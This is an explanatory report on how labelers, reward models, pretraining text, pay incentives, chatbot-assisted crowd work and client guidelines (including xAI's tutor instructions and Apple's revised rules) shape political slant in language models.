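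The two parties supplied equal amounts of data, but the Democrats' set improved the match by about 13 points and the Republicans' by about 7. The gain was larger for Democrats in all four models. This may be because the models already leaned left and moved more easily in that direction, a possibility the researchers mention but did not test. If so, a politically balanced pool of labelers could still produce a model that leans to one side.

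The training also changed replies to posts that had nothing to do with party politics. The researchers used 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts where the forum had decided that the poster did. Three people checked 120 of the candidate posts and could infer the poster's politics from only one. Models trained on Democrats' answers affirmed the poster more warmly than models trained on Republicans' answers, by roughly 0.3 points on a five-point scale.

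In one post, a father refused to let his 14-year-old daughter join the school astronomy club. The Republican-trained version of Llama, Meta's open model, replied that he was not at fault, while the Democrat-trained version called him a concerned parent but questioned his reasons. The most similar item in the training data was a survey question about whether there is enough emphasis on encouraging girls, and the two parties' most common answers to it differed. This resemblance suggests how a political opinion could affect advice about a family argument, but it does not prove that the item caused the replies, and the researchers trained each model only once.

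### Can political leanings spread through neutral content?

Even if most labels concern unpolitical text, labelers' politics might still reach the model indirectly. Liberals and conservatives could prefer different tones or formatting, and a model trained on those preferences might pick up opinions that go with them. One small experiment tested a version of this idea using nationality instead of politics. It used about 600 preference pairs from each of four countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico), all from the unguided conversations in PRISM, the collection of chatbot ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues searched for contradictions. A separate copy of a model with half a billion parameters was trained on each country's pairs and then answered international survey questions.

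None of the four copies reliably matched opinion in the country whose ratings it had learned from better than opinion in the other three countries. All four were closest to American and British opinion. Their writing styles also differed only slightly. A statistical classifier could tell the American-trained copy's text from the British-trained copy's only 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

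This is weak evidence against the idea, since the model was tiny, the training sets were small, and a person's country is not the same as their politics. Still, it contrasts with the results from the Reddit posts. Zhao and colleagues found that political training data can change replies on unpolitical subjects, but the experiment on neutral conversations showed no sign that unpolitical training data changes replies on political subjects.

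### Reward models that lean left without political labels

Human feedback came under suspicion partly because Santurkar and colleagues reported in 2023 that base models, which have learned only to predict text, tended to be more right-leaning and moved left after fine-tuning. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) followed this up by testing reward models.

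Researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. Three existing reward models, all trained on standard preference data, scored the left-leaning statements higher on average. The gap was wider in larger models, although the three also differed in their training data and methods.

The more surprising result came from the researchers' own reward models, which they trained to prefer true statements to false ones. They trained models of three sizes on each of four datasets: claims drawn from Wikipedia, school science questions, questions that invite common misconceptions, and simple truths and falsehoods written by AI. They first removed the few items with political content. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the reward model still scored left-leaning statements higher on average, and the lean usually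 grew with model size.

Nobody chose between political answers in these collections, so labelers' political preferences cannot easily explain the lean. Another possible explanation is that some left-leaning statements are closer to established facts, for instance on climate change. But climate did not stand out in the truth-trained models as it did in the models trained on human preferences. The truth-trained models leaned left most strongly on labor unions, and they scored right-leaning statements higher than left-leaning ones on taxes and the death penalty.

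The lean could also have come from wording. For example, the models might have learned to give lower scores to sentences containing "not", a word that might be more common in both false and right-leaning statements. To test this, Fulay and colleagues trained a much simpler model that could use only short sequences of words. It showed the same lean on the AI-written facts but no clear pattern on the other three collections. The researchers did not identify the cause, but noted that models may learn about politicised issues during pretraining, the initial stage in which they learn to predict text.

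### What the model already learned from existing text

A reward model usually starts as a language model that has already been trained on an enormous amount of text. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested how much of that earlier training's influence remains after training on preferences. They posed questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had the reward model score every item in its vocabulary as an answer. In earlier work, the group had compared two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the one built on Llama to variations of "Freedom".

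The new study found the same contrast across ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the question. Models built on Llama favoured words about individual achievement and ability, while models built on Gemma favoured words about relationships. The researchers then trained their own reward models from both starting points with identical preference data and settings. With about 77,000 pairs, the difference narrowed until about a third of the way through training, then stopped shrinking. Reducing it substantially took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. For reward models built on Qwen, a third family, the difference from the others remained even after 100,000 pairs.

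Both reward models were trained on the same labels, so labelers cannot have caused the difference between them. But the difference narrowed with more labels, which shows that enough labels do change a model's values. The differences in values also do not match the divide between left and right. Psychologists tend to associate care and fairness with liberals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity with conservatives. Gemma's reward models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher than Llama's did, and words about authority and fairness lower. Christian and colleagues thus show that reward models can inherit values from pretraining, but not that this inheritance makes them lean left.

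Ceron and colleagues used AI classifiers to estimate the political leaning of large samples from the training data of three open models. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones at every stage. In the pretraining text, the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents ranged from 1.7 to 2.6. It was higher in the later training data for OLMo 3, at 6.3 in the demonstrations and 4.5 in the DPO data, but a smaller share of that data was political. The DPO figure does not show that anyone preferred left-leaning answers, because it measures the content of the documents and not which answers the labels favour.

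The researchers then compared the documents' positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state, with the models' own. The two were closely correlated (r = 0.88), and the relationship was already present in most of the base models, before any training on preferences. This suggests that pretraining is a more likely cause than labelers. But the correlation covers only eight issues, and the researchers did not retrain a model on politically rebalanced text to see whether its opinions would change. The result is hard to reconcile with the right-leaning base models that Santurkar and colleagues reported, though the two studies used different models and questions.

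### Does the slant depend on the test?

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven reward models on American survey questions, and the results look quite different from a left lean. The models' scores most closely matched the opinions of people from the South and people with less formal education, while groups with more extreme political views ranked low. The ranking of groups was fairly consistent across models. At least one of the seven, UltraRM, was also one of the three in which Fulay and colleagues had found a clear left lean.

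The disagreement probably has a lot to do with what each test measures. Fulay and colleagues compared scores for opposing statements, so a small but regular preference for one side counts as a lean. Elle converted a reward model's scores for the possible answers to a question into percentages and measured how far these were from the percentages in each group of respondents. For a question with two possible answers, the match is

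$$\text{match}=1-|p_{\text{model}}-p_{\text{group}}|$$

where each $p$ is the share given to the first answer. Suppose the model gives 55% to "yes". A group in which 45% say yes gets a match of 0.90, and one in which 90% say yes gets 0.65. By this measure the model is closer to the group whose majority disagrees with it. Divided groups will tend to look well represented by any reward model that gives similar scores to all the answers, whatever its politics.

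The measured lean also depends on the choice of topics. The reward models tested by Fulay and colleagues favoured the left on climate and the right on taxes, so a test with more tax questions would have found a smaller overall left lean. A language model wrote the study's statements and may have written more convincingly for one side. The left lean is real, as it has appeared in several kinds of test, but a single score is a poor basis for estimating how much slant there is for labelers to explain.

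### How much could labelers explain?

Pretraining text is the best-supported source of the slant, because much of the slant appears before labelers' preferences are used in training. Labelers could add to it. The reward models trained on human preferences leaned especially strongly left on climate, while those trained on truthfulness data did not, as one would expect if the preference data contributed. But the two sets of reward models also started from different language models, so the labels may not explain the difference. None of these studies recorded the politics of the people who labelled a commercial model's training data.

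The influence of guidelines is harder to separate from that of labelers, since every label reflects both. Guidelines can address politics directly, as xAI's guidelines for its tutors did, and a labeler who follows them may choose answers they disagree with. Guidelines can also have political effects without mentioning politics. Under a rule against demeaning answers, for example, someone has to decide what is demeaning, and the ratings of toxic posts suggest that liberals and conservatives would sometimes decide differently. The more precisely the rule defines the term, the less the labeler's politics should matter and the more the client's should.

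However, explicit political guidelines are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Fulay and colleagues also found a left lean in a reward model trained on Anthropic's 2022 data, for which the company's researchers let workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

An experiment could separate these causes by giving the same pairs of answers to labelers of known politics, randomly assigning the labelers to different guidelines, and training several starting models on each set of labels. Researchers would then need to measure the models' opinions with more than one test. Ali and colleagues varied the labelers' politics but measured tone and toxicity rather than opinions. Zhao and colleagues measured opinions, but their training data came from majority survey responses, so no labelers read the answers or followed guidelines.

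## How do pay and working conditions change the labels?

A labeler's opinions can influence a model only if the labeler reads the answers and reports an honest judgment. Careful reading takes time, and depending on how vendors pay, labelers who take that time can earn less.

### What a labeler gains by hurrying

Suppose a vendor uses piece pay, giving labelers 50 cents for each preference pair, and comparing two answers properly takes two minutes. A careful labeler completes 30 pairs an hour and earns 15 dollars. A labeler who spends one minute on each pair earns 30 dollars an hour, if the vendor has enough pairs to hand out and doesn't notice the rushed work.

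The risk of losing the job could cancel this gain. Suppose the labeler expects another 500 hours of work and could earn 12 dollars an hour elsewhere. Being removed would then cost the labeler 500 × 3, or 1,500 dollars. Hurrying earns an extra 15 dollars an hour, so it pays as long as the chance of removal is below 1% for each hour worked. At 60 pairs an hour, the vendor would have to catch and remove a hurrying labeler about once in every 6,000 labels to eliminate the incentive.

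If the vendor raises the rate so that careful work earns 20 dollars an hour, hurrying brings in an extra 20, but losing the job now costs 500 × 8, or 4,000 dollars. The break-even chance of removal falls to 0.5%. Better pay therefore makes light checking more effective, but without any checking it only increases the reward for speed.

Real labelers don't all behave like this, and the effect of pay on them is less certain than the arithmetic. Kuruvila, Naidu and Song (2026), in *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, registered an experiment on how payments and performance bonuses affect who signs up for online surveys and whether they answer for themselves. But careless work is common in some projects. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) used 41 online workers to judge whether "they" referred to one person or several, and had to disregard the answers of 23. Paying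 all 41 raised the cost of 100 usable examples from about $41 to $93.

Clicking at random is the fastest shortcut, and it adds noise that pulls the recorded preference toward an even split. But it is risky, because a random clicker will fail gold questions, which are test items with known answers. A labeler who wants to keep the job does better to guess which answer the reviewer expects.

Guessing the expected answer has the opposite effect on the data. In the rent control example, 70% of labelers honestly prefer A. If half of those who prefer B choose A because it seems safer, the recorded share rises to 85% and the fitted reward gap roughly doubles, from 0.85 to 1.73. Two labelers picked at random would agree 74.5% of the time instead of 58%. The labels would look more reliable to the client, even though fewer labelers were reporting their own view.

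A third shortcut is to give the task to a chatbot.

### How many labelers use chatbots?

The best-known estimate of how many crowd workers use language models for their tasks comes from a 2023 paper, *Crowd Workers Widely Use LLMs for Text Production*. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise scientific abstracts. They estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model, based on keystroke records and a classifier trained to recognise AI-written text. Summarising is a tedious task that chatbots do easily, so the researchers warned that the figure might not apply to other tasks.

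Veselovsky and a larger group then repeated the task on Prolific for *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*. About a third of 161 workers appeared to have used a language model. In a second experiment, with 720 workers, the researchers directly asked some of them not to use one and showed them the abstract as an image so they could not copy it. Estimated use fell from 27.6% to 15.9%. A vaguer request to write "in your own words" had almost no effect. The work was published in a journal in 2025, but the preprint is from October 2023, so the figures describe the first year of ChatGPT. The preprint lists Prolific among the authors' employers.

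Workers who admitted using a language model finished in 21.9% less time, which raises hourly earnings by 28% when pay is per task. They were also unlikely to lose pay over quality, since the summaries classified as AI-written kept more of the abstracts' key terms than the others. Workers whom the researchers had directly asked not to use a language model kept fewer of these terms, so the request also lowered quality by this measure.

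More recent estimates of language model use vary widely between platforms. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) gave the same short privacy survey to people on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in the summer of 2025. They flagged 8% of 50 Prolific participants and 83.7% of 49 Mechanical Turk participants for using a language model, but had no independent proof of who had used one. When they asked another 50 Prolific participants not to use AI, they flagged none, though the drop from four could be due to chance. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced suspected use but made the data worse. For *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026) compared the keystrokes of 928 Prolific participants with their submitted text. About 9% had apparently not typed their own answers, despite measures to deter this.

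In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched ChatGPT histories donated by 408 Prolific workers with records of 712,930 tasks that these workers had submitted between December 2022 and February 2026. They therefore did not have to infer chatbot use from writing style or keystrokes. Although 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on at least one task, it had contributed to only 1% of the submissions, and that share did not rise detectably over the three years. Twenty-one workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

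This is the strongest evidence available, and it suggests that the early estimates reflect summarising more than online work in general. The estimate from the donated records could be too low, because about three-quarters of the donors also used other AI services, and the researchers did not have those histories. People with more to hide may also have declined to share their records. But everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly, which would tend to raise the estimate.

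A few workers who rely on chatbots can affect more of the data in commercial labelling, where one person may label thousands of items. InstructGPT's comparisons came from about 40 contractors. If two of them had relied on a chatbot, they could have supplied a twentieth of the data, or more if they worked faster than the others.

The workers whom Sehgal and colleagues studied had little reason to fear rejection. Researchers approved payment for 99.6% of chatbot-assisted submissions, about the same as for the rest. Among submissions in which workers had used ChatGPT against explicit instructions, they paid for all 60 that had a recorded payment decision. Chatbot use was more common on better-paid tasks, even after adjustment for how long the tasks took. The calculation above predicts this when nobody checks, though better-paid tasks may also be harder.

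Less is known about work for AI developers. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects. One said people are removed "all the time" for using AI, and another admitted using it. Mercor, a vendor that employed two of them, said its contracts forbid the practice and it immediately removes anyone it confirms has broken the rule. According to Futurism, a Mercor spokeswoman told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company had caught some contractors using AI to rate AI outputs. None of these accounts includes an estimate of how often contractors do this.

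A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox that they either paid no attention and chose at random, which adds noise, or deliberately chose the worst answer to sabotage the training, which is a label flip.

Even researchers who expect participants to use chatbots often don't know what to do about it. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers online. Forty-four had noticed AI-generated responses, and six of those 44 had left such responses in their data without marking them. Researchers with more than five years' experience were more likely to have noticed AI-generated responses, which suggests that less experienced researchers missed some.

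### A chatbot's errors are shared

Suppose five people label each pair, and each gets 20% of pairs wrong, independently of the others. The majority will be wrong on about 6% of pairs. If three of the five instead submit answers from the same chatbot, which also gets 20% wrong and gives all three the same answer, the majority will be wrong on 20% of pairs, because those three votes always decide the result. The error rate would still be 20% with 50 labelers if 30 of them used the chatbot this way.

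The errors are also likely to be skewed in one direction. A chatbot that favours long answers will push the labels of everyone who consults it towards long answers, and those labelers would also agree with each other more often. Language models tend to lean left, so a labeler who passes political comparisons to a chatbot could add that lean to the preference data, whatever the labeler's own politics.

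When labelers use chatbots without disclosing it, the client wrongly believes it has an independent human check on its models. The AI use itself is not necessarily a problem, since developers already use AI feedback openly and a chatbot's label may be more accurate than a tired person's. Undisclosed use is also hard to detect in preference labels. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) explains that AI-text detectors rely on writing style, which a choice between two answers doesn't have. Sehgal and colleagues found choices, ratings or exact answers in about half of the assisted submissions, and Prolific's detector covers only open-ended questions.

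Labelers can pick up a model's bias without breaking any rule if their labeling software suggests answers. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this in a preregistered experiment, one whose hypotheses are set in advance. The 410 participants assigned themes, such as mistrust of vaccines, to excerpts from community conversations in New York and Boston. Five people read each excerpt. Some participants worked unaided, while others saw labels suggested by a language model and could accept or ignore them.

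In the New York excerpts, 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had chosen were also applied by a majority of the participants who worked unaided. When participants could see GPT-4's suggestions, this rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the software displayed them. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five people applied rose from 8% to 38% when the software highlighted the suggestions in advance. One label, for people who based their vaccine decisions on data, rose from 4 uses to 19. A researcher counting motives for vaccination would have drawn different conclusions from the labels made with and without suggestions.

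With suggestions, the participants failed about as many comprehension checks as without them and took no less time, so they were not just rushing through the task. They also felt more confident. In a subjective task, a plausible suggestion seems to be enough to change a careful person's decision.

Schroeder and colleagues also compared the models with each other, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the majority label from unaided people and Llama scored 0.44, but Llama scored 0.62 against GPT-4. The models' theme labels were closer to each other than to the people's, so labelers who use different chatbots may still make some of the same errors. When the researchers treated the GPT-4-assisted labels as the truth, GPT-4's own score rose to 0.79. A developer who used such labels as gold questions would penalise labelers for disagreeing with GPT-4.

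The experiment had people label themes in transcripts rather than choose between answers, and its results cannot show whether the suggestions made the labels better or worse. Experts might also resist suggestions more than online workers did.

### Spam at Scale AI

Scale AI is a large labelling vendor in which Meta bought a 49% stake in 2025. In June of that year, the magazine *Inc.* reported on internal documents from Bulba Experts, a Scale programme that was supposed to have specialists help train Google's AI. According to Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, the documents describe large amounts of spam between March 2023 and April 2024, and define spam as "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes".

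Former contractors told *Inc.* that many spammers were still paid, and that some returned after Scale removed them. A former manager who oversaw the review of submissions said that nobody verified the degrees some projects required, and that another team once "dumped 800 spammers" into the manager's group. Supervisors were advised to run submissions through a tool for detecting ChatGPT's writing. Some memos called for excluding contributors from whole countries, including Kenya and Pakistan, which would have removed honest workers along with the spammers.

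Scale said the story contained many inaccuracies, and that the documents showed the company catching and deleting spam before delivering work to clients. Both accounts could be partly true. A vendor can pay for a large amount of spam and still delete most of it before delivery, and Google could have discarded more on arrival. Gibberish is easy to remove at either stage, but fluent text with wrong facts is much harder to spot.

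The documents therefore show that Scale had trouble controlling who did the work, but not that the spam changed a Google model. Showing that it did would require knowing how much spam remained in the delivered batches, whether Google trained on them, and how the model would have behaved without them. Landymore wonders whether the spam helps explain mistakes in Google's AI search summaries, but offers no evidence.

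### Who is using the account?

Outlier, a labelling platform owned by Scale, pays people in Europe and the United States far more than people in poorer countries for similar work. This has created a market in accounts. For *Scams and Shadow Workers*, reporters from AlgorithmWatch, a European watchdog group, posed as buyers and sellers. When they advertised an Outlier account in exchange for 60% of its earnings, six people in Kenya discussed taking it. One said he already worked on a Canadian's account for half the pay. Another seller mentioned a rate of $35 an hour. At that rate, a worker who kept 40% would earn $14 an hour, slightly less than the median wage of labelers in one American survey.

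The investigation can't establish how common the practice is. The reporters paid $100 for an account that the seller never handed over, so some of the offers are fraudulent. One Kenyan who managed a group of workers complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts, which suggests that its checks catch some such accounts. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it deactivates suspicious accounts as necessary.

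Account rental damages the data by giving clients false information about who produced each label, even when the renter is a skilled and conscientious labeler. A client who pays for American opinions may be getting Kenyan ones, and a qualification test doesn't measure the labeler's skill if someone else took it. If one person or team controls several accounts, agreement between those accounts isn't independent evidence that a label is right. In the keystroke study by Asher and colleagues, participants who had apparently not written their own answers were more than twice as likely as others to share a location with another participant.

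### Time limits, unclear scoring and fear of removal

The fullest account of working conditions is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), by AWU-CWA, a union that organises workers at Google and its contractors, and TechEquity, an advocacy group. Both have an interest in the subject. They surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 of them. They recruited through social media and worker networks, which probably attracted people with grievances, and some respondents did content moderation or writing instead of labelling. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to the whole workforce, but the descriptions of how workers are paid and how their work is checked are still informative.

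The median wage was 15 dollars an hour. About 69% of respondents had to meet an estimated time for each task, and more than half of these said it was often too short for accurate work. Some workers said they received no pay for time beyond the estimate. Under that rule, someone who spends ten minutes on a five-minute task earns half the normal hourly rate, so capped hourly pay penalises careful work much as piece pay does. On some projects, the task expires at the time limit and the worker gets nothing.

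Deadlines like these encourage labelers to skim or to pick the longer answer, which adds bias as well as random error to the labels. One union member, who rated Google's AI through the contractor GlobalLogic, said managers told raters who didn't know something to "just ask Gemini", Google's model, instead of researching it. If so, managers were encouraging raters to repeat the model's errors in the data meant to correct them.

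Half of respondents also called the standards for staying in the job somewhat unclear, and another 36% called them very unclear. Some received no explanation when a reviewer rejected their work. Nearly a third (31%) had been suspended, usually without pay. One said a manager had reversed a three-month suspension that seemed to have come from an automated flag.

Fear of removal discourages random clicking, as the calculation of the cost of losing the job implies. But it also gives honest labelers a reason to hide disagreement, since a reviewer may treat that as an error too. The pressure is greatest on people with no other income. In the union survey, 45% of respondents had no other job. WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* cites university research in which only about 8% of European data workers depended on this work as their main source of income. The two surveys reached different groups, and neither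 shows how much the labelers for any particular AI model depend on the work.

One GlobalLogic worker said the company expected 97% accuracy, measured against guidelines that did not cover many of the answers raters saw. A labeler who reads carefully and still disagrees with the reviewer on one item in ten can reach 97% only by learning to predict the reviewer's answers.

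## What happens when an employer or client tells labelers what to prefer?

Labelers who must reach 97% accuracy are scored against answers that come from the client's guidelines, or from reviewers who interpret them. Whoever writes the guidelines can therefore change everyone's labels, which a single labeler with strong opinions cannot do. The resulting labels can look like good work because people who follow the same rule agree with one another.

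Since every developer instructs its labelers, the problem is to say when an instruction stops being a description of the product and becomes manipulation.

### How guidelines act on labels

A rule against one-sided answers is vague until someone defines "one-sided", and labelers then have to apply that definition to questions its writer never considered. Worked examples show them how to handle many of the cases the definition leaves unclear. Coyne notes that Ziegler and colleagues gave their labelers about 100 of their own comparisons as examples in a 2019 project. If all the examples of one-sided answers in the guidelines happen to lean left, labelers will learn to notice left-leaning answers, even if the definition is neutral.

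In the rent control example, 70% of labelers honestly prefer A, the balanced answer. Suppose the client adds a rule that a direct question deserves a direct answer. Half the labelers follow it and always choose B, while the rest vote as before. The share preferring A falls to 35%. With $\beta=0.1$, the exact solution favoured A by about 4,800 to 1 before the rule and favours B by about 490 to 1 after it. Without the rule, if one labeler in ten always chose B, the share would fall only to 63%, and the model would still favour A by about 200 to 1.

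Reviewers enforce the rule by returning labels that break it, and vendors remove people who break it too often. How much this discourages political disagreement depends on the accuracy target. Suppose 2% of a labeler's items are political, and the labeler departs from the guidelines on 70% of those. That lowers the labeler's accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, nearly half of the three points of error that a 97% target allows. Under a 75% cut-off, like the one in InstructGPT's screening, the same disagreement would hardly matter. A client can therefore suppress political disagreement unintentionally by setting a high target.

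### The same instruction in three roles

Coyne distinguishes three roles for labelers: extending the client's judgment, supplying evidence and holding authority. Each role implies a different way of running the work. Evidence has two rows in the table below because evidence about facts and evidence about a community's views call for different methods.

| Role of the labelers | Whom to hire | A suitable question | How to check the work | How to combine labels |
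|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the client's judgment | People who judge as the client would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Gold labels and agreement | One winner is usually enough |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant expertise | Given what you know, is this true? | Agreement | One winner is usually enough |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Neither gold labels nor agreement | Keep the share on each side |
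| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | Neither gold labels nor agreement | Whatever is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

An instruction such as "prefer the answer that takes no side on rent control" is an ordinary product decision if labelers are extending the client's judgment. Coyne accepts that developers have an interest in how their models talk to customers, much as they do in the rest of their product. If the client has hired housing economists to supply evidence about how rent control affects the supply of flats, the same instruction discards the knowledge the client is paying for. If the client wants to learn what the public considers fair, the instruction replaces the public's view with the client's own. And if a representative group is supposed to decide how the model handles such questions, the client has taken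 back the decision it claimed to hand over.

Whether it makes sense to remove labelers who disagree with the client also depends on the labelers' role. In the first role, it is sensible quality control. In the last, Coyne calls combining such removals with independent authority "flatly inconsistent", because labelers can't have that authority if they lose their place for using it.

In 2022, Anthropic's researchers kept a Slack channel where they discussed hard cases with workers. The workers were supposed to use their own judgment, and Coyne points out that the discussions diluted it, though perhaps unavoidably. Such discussions would be good management if the workers' job were to apply the researchers' standard.

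Coyne recommends authority for politically controversial questions, such as whether a model should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. Who won is a factual matter, but Coyne thinks the public should have a say in whether a widely used product may decline to give the answer.

This recommendation is hard to follow because a sample that represents Americans doesn't represent a German user of the same model, and a majority can vote for the model to evade a question about a settled fact. Coyne also gives a reason for developers to keep the decision, which is that it is then clear who is responsible for the result. A developer that openly sets its own political rules may be easier to hold to account than one that points to a panel it selected and briefed.

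The same choice arises when an AI model applies written principles in place of labelers. Coyne argues that such principles, unlike a bare instruction to avoid harm, are often specific enough to reflect their writers' preferences. In one variation, a group from outside the company chooses the principles, so the AI model applies that group's judgment instead of the developer's.

### When does an instruction become manipulation?

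Disclosure is the most obvious test. Users who know that a company trains its model to oppose rent control can discount what the model says on the subject. The test also catches the "responsibility laundering" that Coyne warns of, in which a developer advertises its labels as the judgment of experts or the public while keeping control of the result. The same guidelines would be unobjectionable if the company called them its own policy. But disclosure isn't sufficient, because a published rule can still reward false answers.

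A second test is whether the client would apply the same rule with the political sides swapped. If labelers must mark down a joke about one party's leader, would the client also have them mark down the same joke about the other's? This test is easy to try and needs no theory of neutrality. It is unreliable when the evidence favors one side, because a rule that gives both sides equal credit will then reward some bad answers.

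Accuracy is the firmest of the tests where it applies. Whether rent control reduces building is partly a factual question, and a guideline that made labelers reject well-supported findings on it would corrupt the data, whichever side benefited. Accuracy is much less useful for judging whether cheaper rents for existing tenants are worth the drawbacks. Many political questions mix facts and values, so a client's guidelines can pass this test and still favor one side on every value judgment.

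Letting labelers object helps clients correct bad rules, because labelers see cases that the guideline writers didn't foresee. A client that only wants labelers to apply its own judgment may still overrule their objections. But a right to object is of little use to labelers who receive no explanation for rejected work and fear suspension, as some workers in the American union survey did, so a lack of objections is poor evidence that a guideline is fair.

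Accuracy and an honest account of whose judgment the labels represent seem to matter most. A company can provide both and still write a specification that many people dislike.

### What xAI told its tutors

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, calls its labelers tutors and makes a chatbot called Grok. In February 2025 Business Insider reported on internal documents that xAI used to train them. As Snoswell, in *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?*, summarises the report, xAI instructed tutors to look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok* adds, also from Business Insider, that internal reviewers had instructions to challenge Grok's answers on feminism, socialism and other progressive topics.

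The documents also set out a more neutral aim, with rules that are reasonable on their own. Grok should not "impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias", nor should it claim that both sides of a debate have merit when they don't.

xAI could defend the one-sided part as a correction. Language models do tend to lean left, and a developer that wants a neutral model may need to tell labelers which way the errors run. Whether this works depends on how large the lean is and when the correction stops. Suppose 20% of a model's political answers slant left and 5% slant right, and each round of training removes four-fifths of the slanted answers that labelers are looking for. If they look only for left-leaning ones, the first round leaves 4% slanting left and 5% slanting right, which is close to balance. After a second round the figures are 0.8% and 5%. The instruction that corrected the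 lean has now produced the opposite one, and labelers who look only for "woke ideology" won't report it.

A rule to look for ideological slant of any kind, with examples from left and right, would correct the larger problem faster and stop near balance. The documents therefore fail the swap test. "Woke" has no agreed meaning, so two tutors could apply it to different answers. A tutor could also apply it to an accurate statement about discrimination, in which case the guidelines would fail on accuracy too. The published accounts don't establish how often that happened or how tutors voted.

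The instructions also did not make Grok reliably conservative. *Grok Grok*, an early 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, describes the model as "rather woke" and extremely critical of both Musk and Donald Trump. This is one writer's impression, but it fits the evidence that much of a model's political lean is present before labelers' preferences enter the training.

### Why Grok's shift in 2025 can't be credited to labelers

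Grok's public answers did move to the right later that year. The New York Times tested them with 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, reporters put the questions to Grok through xAI's programming interface, each time adding one of the company's past system prompts, the written instructions a chatbot receives before every conversation.

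By July 11, answers to more than half of the questions had moved right, mainly on government and the economy. About a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, as FlowingData notes. The count alone is not overwhelming evidence, because if 21 answers moved right and 14 left, tossing a coin for each would produce a split at least that uneven about three times in ten. The division by subject is more informative, because chance would be unlikely to move economic answers one way and social answers the other.

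Some answers changed sharply, including those about political violence. With the May prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. In June, after Grok told a user that right-wing violence "tends to be more deadly", Musk accused it of repeating the established media and promised a fix. With the July 6 prompt, which called for "politically incorrect" answers, Grok associated the left with more violent incidents. Incidents and deaths are different measures, so a user who saw only one of these answers would get an incomplete picture.

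In these tests the reporters changed the system prompt, and Grok's answers differed because of a few sentences that an employee could edit in minutes. Changing a prompt doesn't alter what a model learned from its labels, so the labels can't explain the difference. Training on labels does affect how closely a model follows its instructions, though, so different labels might have made Grok respond to the July prompt more or less strongly.

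The speed of the public changes supports the same conclusion. eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025) reports that Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called this an "idiotic response", and by the next morning Grok was naming low fertility rates. New labels take weeks to collect, and the developer then has to train on them.

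A version of Grok for businesses, which runs without xAI's editorial prompts, better reflects what the model learned in training. The Decoder describes its answers to the same questions as much more neutral, and similar to those of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. This is evidence against the idea that xAI's tutors pushed Grok far to the right. But other studies find that ChatGPT and Gemini lean left, so the tutors could have offset part of a stronger left lean, or had no measurable effect. To find out, xAI would have to train the same starting model with and without the political guidelines, and compare the two with no system prompt.

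System prompts can also slant a model with no labelers involved. In February 2025, Grok briefly blocked results saying that Musk and Trump spread misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee for changing the prompt without approval. Outsiders can study such changes because xAI publishes Grok's system prompts, but the public learned of xAI's instructions to tutors through a press investigation.

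### Apple's revised guidelines

Guidelines for Apple's labelers have also leaked. The news organisation Politico obtained two versions, one in use from 2024 to early 2025 and the other issued in March 2025. 9to5Mac reports that the guidelines applied to about 200 people who label data for Apple's models at the Barcelona office of Transperfect, a translation and data company.

According to iThinkDifferent's *How Trump’s return is reshaping Apple AI guidelines ahead of 2026 launch*, the new version of Apple's guidelines rewords passages that bluntly described intolerance and systemic racism. It treats diversity and equity, which the old version called essential values, as controversial subjects. Labelers must also treat elections, vaccines and diversity programmes as more sensitive than before.

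AppleInsider reports that Apple and Transperfect deny that the policy changed, though they do not dispute that the guidelines are updated regularly. The revision came two months after Trump returned to office. The timing suggests a connection, but it could be a coincidence, given how often the guidelines are revised.

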